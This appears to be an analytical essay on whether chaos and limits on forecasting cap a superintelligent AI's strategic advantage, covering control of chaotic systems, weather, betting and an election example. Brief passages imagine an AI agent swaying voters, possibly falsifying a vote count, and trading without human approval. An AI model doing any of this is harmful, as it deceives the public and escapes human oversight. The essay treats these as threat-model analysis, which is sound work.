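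Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that performance at some tasks has a ceiling, even for a mind with unlimited memory and computing power. In a chaotic system, uncertainty at the scale of atoms eventually grows large enough to ruin any forecast. They add that at many other tasks it is possible to do much better than people do. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, computers play chess far better than people, and nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead in pinball. Chaos theory alone does not show whether running a company is most like noughts and crosses, chess or pinball.

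AI Impacts also argues that a forecaster may need more than modest ability even where simple rules do best, because finding the right rule can be hard. In the AI Weather Quest's winter round, for example, most teams' forecasts for four weeks ahead failed to beat the long-run average, even though every team had access to it.

Unless it is quantified, the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning. Someone could have argued 10,000 years ago that the world is chaotic, that plans need predictions, and that a cleverer species would therefore gain little. People have since planned harvests, bridges and Moon landings by finding parts of the world they could predict. Nobody has shown that people have already found nearly all the predictable parts, which would be necessary to show that a more capable agent would gain little.

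### The test scores of chief executives

Barak and Edelman also cite the average scores of Swedish men in the army's entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
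| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

One argument is that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on intelligence tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. Doctors and lawyers score higher than politicians and executives, which proponents take as a sign that intelligence matters less for long-range decisions.

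The table is weak evidence for this. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, although larger companies presumably need more long-range planning. The heads of the largest companies score almost the same as lawyers. The classification of jobs is also doubtful. A reader commenting on the essay points out that scientists pursue long-range programmes too, such as Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman later turned into a proof.

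Scores like these can arise even if intelligence helps executives a lot. AI Impacts notes that a trade-off between intelligence and another useful quality, such as charisma, would explain them. Suppose companies choose the most suitable 0.1% of men, and test scores correlate at 0.25 with suitability. The chosen men would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in suitability but only 0.84 in test scores, about the same as the heads of the largest Swedish companies. A higher score would still make a man more suitable on average, however high his score already was.

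Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a long-running study of gifted young Americans. Among those in the top 1% for ability, 7.5% of the highest-scoring quarter later earned patents, compared with 3.8% of the lowest-scoring quarter. In a group selected at one in 10,000, 19% did. So greater ability still helps at the top of the human range, at least with inventing. But inventing is mostly what Barak and Edelman would call short-range work, and we can't tell from these results what happens far above the human range.

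### What more thinking can add

Sotala also reports two arguments that intelligence soon stops helping. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that an agent in an unpredictable world has to examine exponentially more possibilities. Frank Martela, a philosopher, argues that predicting further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements. If each step of a plan can turn out in three ways, ten steps have 59,049 possible outcomes and twenty have about 3.5 billion. An agent that could examine a million times as many outcomes as a person could plan only about 12 steps further ahead.

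Good forecasters don't examine every possibility, however. People's mental simulations usually involve about three causes, according to research that Sotala cites. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. His main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. An AI could also consider whether the government would keep that promise, along with many other causes. One professor's success proves little, but superforecasters also looked further ahead than other people without examining vastly more possibilities.

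Sotala replies more broadly that a limit on prediction does not imply that people are close to it. The size of the human brain depends on constraints such as the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy. It would be a coincidence if these had limited its growth to just the point where more intelligence stops being useful.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers how far an AI could improve its predictions by modifying itself. He uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*:

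P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning, then sees a poll result that is three times as likely if the candidate is going to win as if not. The rule raises the chance to 75%. According to Benthall, a forecaster can improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy:** It can apply the rule more exactly, but not better than perfectly.
- **Speed:** It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
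- **Starting beliefs:** A better *P*(*H*) would help, but an agent cannot improve this by thought alone, because what it learns about the world comes from data.
- **Data:** It can collect better data, but only by interacting with the world.

An agent that thought about the same poll for a thousand years would still arrive at 75%. Benthall concludes that an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data to improve its predictions. This agrees with the data-processing inequality, under which a forecast can't contain more information about the outcome than the observations it is based on.

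But Benthall's argument doesn't show how close anyone is to using the existing data perfectly. ECMWF's neural network made better forecasts than its physics-based model from the same starting state. Forecasters also haven't thought of every hypothesis, so more thinking can produce one that existing data already support. And an AI that can search the internet or buy satellite images can collect more data, though Benthall leaves open how hard it would be to get better data.

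### Acting without a long forecast

AI Impacts describes stories in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with nanofactories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous because the chain would pass through chaotic systems that no intelligence can predict.

An agent that can watch what happens and try again needs much less foresight. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If the agent has to commit to every step at the start, the plan works 12% of the time. If it can check each step and make one more independent attempt after a failure, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the plan works 82% of the time. Sotala considers a complete master plan impossible, but expects that an AI could adapt to events faster than its human opponents. Expert players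 also win games by adapting, without having worked out the whole game at the first move.

Agents can also stay in situations that are easy to predict. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that brings it back, so they rarely need to predict a long series of bounces. Engineers similarly run trains on rails. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to make its surroundings less chaotic, since this makes plans easier to design.

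An agent can also make up for limited foresight by keeping its options open. Suppose a factory will earn $100 million in one of two countries and nothing in the other, depending on an election that is too close to call. Choosing a country now is worth $50 million on average. Reserving a site in both for a total of $10 million, then building after the result is known, is worth $90 million.

People can use all these methods too. The methods weaken the claim that strategy needs long-range prediction, but they also reduce what a more capable agent would gain from predicting better than people. Its advantage would have to come from noticing changes sooner, responding faster or having better responses ready.

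### Steering what nobody can foresee

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaotic systems with small nudges. Such systems contain regular patterns that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them, but any small disturbance drives the system away from the pattern. The controller waits until the system comes close to one of these patterns, then keeps nudging it back.

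Lorenz's doubling rule shows how this works. The rule turns two-thirds into two-thirds, but it turns a number 0.004 above two-thirds into one 0.008 below. Suppose a controller can read each number to within 0.001 and change it by up to 0.01. A number within 0.005 of two-thirds comes up about once every 100 steps. Once one does, the controller can keep the sequence within 0.002 of two-thirds indefinitely by canceling the error it measures at each step. A forecaster with equally accurate readings would lose track of the uncontrolled sequence within about nine steps.

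Control requires accurate readings and large enough nudges. If the readings could be wrong by 0.006, the number could stray 0.012 from two-thirds. The rule would double this to 0.024, and a nudge of 0.01 could not stop the gap from growing. The size of the nudge needed also depends on the pattern. The rule turns 0.3 into 0.6, so holding the sequence at 0.3 would take a nudge of 0.3 at every step. The controller also has to keep making corrections, because an error of 0.002 grows to about a quarter within seven steps.

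Controlling the weather would be far harder. AI Impacts notes that people can already influence it a little by seeding clouds, but that control would require daily adjustments as uncertainty grows. Simulations show that changing the weather might take little force, but that directing the change would be hard. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changes much smaller than today's measurement errors led to quite different weather in Europe 15 days later, but the researchers did not choose what that weather would be.

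An agent could in principle find the right changes by using Vonich and Hakim's tuning method to aim for the weather it wants instead of the weather that occurred. In GraphCast, changes about as large as ordinary errors in weather maps were enough to improve the forecast. But most of the improvement did not carry over to a second model, so changes designed with GraphCast might well fail in the real atmosphere.

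The agent would also have to make its changes in the real atmosphere. Warming all the air above a square 1,000 kilometres wide by a tenth of a degree takes about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what the world uses in half a day. Acting earlier would take less force. If a disturbance doubles every day and a half, a push made 15 days ahead can be about a thousand times weaker than one made on the day. But measurement errors grow just as fast, so the agent would need to know the initial state of the atmosphere about a thousand times more precisely than it wants to control the result. It therefore can't choose the effect of a single push further ahead than it can forecast.

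Making an activity less dependent on the weather is often easier than predicting or controlling the weather. A roof over a stadium, for example, protects a match from rain.

### An election one year ahead

Suppose an agent wants a candidate to win a two-candidate election a year from now. The agent's best forecast gives the candidate 49% of the vote, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate then has a 40% chance of winning. Reducing the standard deviation to 3.5 points would only change that chance to 39%, and a more accurate forecast would not by itself change how anyone votes.

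The agent could do more by influencing the election. If it could add one point to the candidate's share, the chance of winning would rise from 40% to 50%. On the eve of the election, when the standard deviation might be 2 points, the same gain would raise the chance from 31% to 50%. But if the forecast had fallen to 45% by then, an extra point would raise it only from about 0.6% to 2.3%. An agent that had kept its money could spend it on a closer race instead. Waiting also has a drawback, since some voters will already have made up their minds.

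The agent does not need to predict how each voter will respond to win votes. AI Impacts argues that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, because even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second. Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and give the example of trying to talk a child out of a toy. But if a message has a one in 100 chance of changing each voter's mind, independently of the others, sending it to a million voters will win over about 10,000, give or take 100.

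The agent does need to know whether the message works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect, it needs an experiment with about 160,000 people who see the message and 160,000 who don't. It has to collect that data, and the effect may change before election day. The other side can run experiments too, and if it has similar AI tools, much of the influence may cancel out.

Insurance can protect the agent if it cares only about money. Suppose it will lose $1 million if its candidate loses, and a prediction market sells 60-cent contracts that each pay $1 if that happens. Buying a million contracts leaves the agent $600,000 worse off whoever wins. The contracts remove the uncertainty but not the expected loss, and they don't help an agent that cares who governs.

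A candidate might fall ill, or a war might start. Sotala notes that superforecasters could not predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could answer questions about what would follow, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. A more capable agent might likewise respond well to an event it had not predicted.

A year before the election, then, persuasion might noticeably improve the candidate's chances, but it could not guarantee a win in a close race. An agent could come closer to certainty by falsifying the count, but its success would depend on how secure the voting system was. Barak and Edelman recommend using short-range AI to make important computer systems harder to hack, which would help protect them from human attackers as well as AI.

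### Small advantages, used many times

An agent that predicts better than others can have an advantage over them even when the same limit applies to everyone. Even if nobody can predict the weather beyond two weeks, an energy trader whose forecasts are useful for six days can make money from one whose forecasts are useful for five.

A small advantage becomes powerful when an agent can use it often. Suppose an agent wins 51% of its even-money bets. Its chance of being ahead is 51% after one bet, about 74% after 1,000 independent bets of equal size, and about 98% after 10,000. If it instead stakes 2% of its money each time, its typical wealth after 10,000 bets is more than seven times what it started with. The agent never has to forecast beyond the next bet. Placing 10,000 bets would take 27 years at one a day, but only 100 days for an AI that could place 100 independent bets a day.

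The result depends on the bets being independent. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.01, the chance of being ahead never rises much above 58%, however many equal bets the agent makes. Opponents may also learn to avoid bets they are likely to lose, and large bets can move prices until the advantage disappears. Repetition does not help with something that happens only once, such as a particular presidential election.

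Short, repeated tasks are also easier to learn. Barak and Edelman point out that training an AI by trial and error gets harder the longer the reward is delayed. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps. An AI trained this way would get plenty of feedback on one-day bets but almost none on ten-year strategies.

Barak and Edelman would expect people to benefit from such short-range skill, because people could use the same AI tools. This is a good reply when people have time to check the AI's advice. An AI adviser can explain each short step, whereas a board would have to trust a ten-year strategy blindly. But if an opportunity lasts one minute and a manager needs ten to understand and approve the trade, the firm with the human chief executive must either miss it or let its AI trade without approval.
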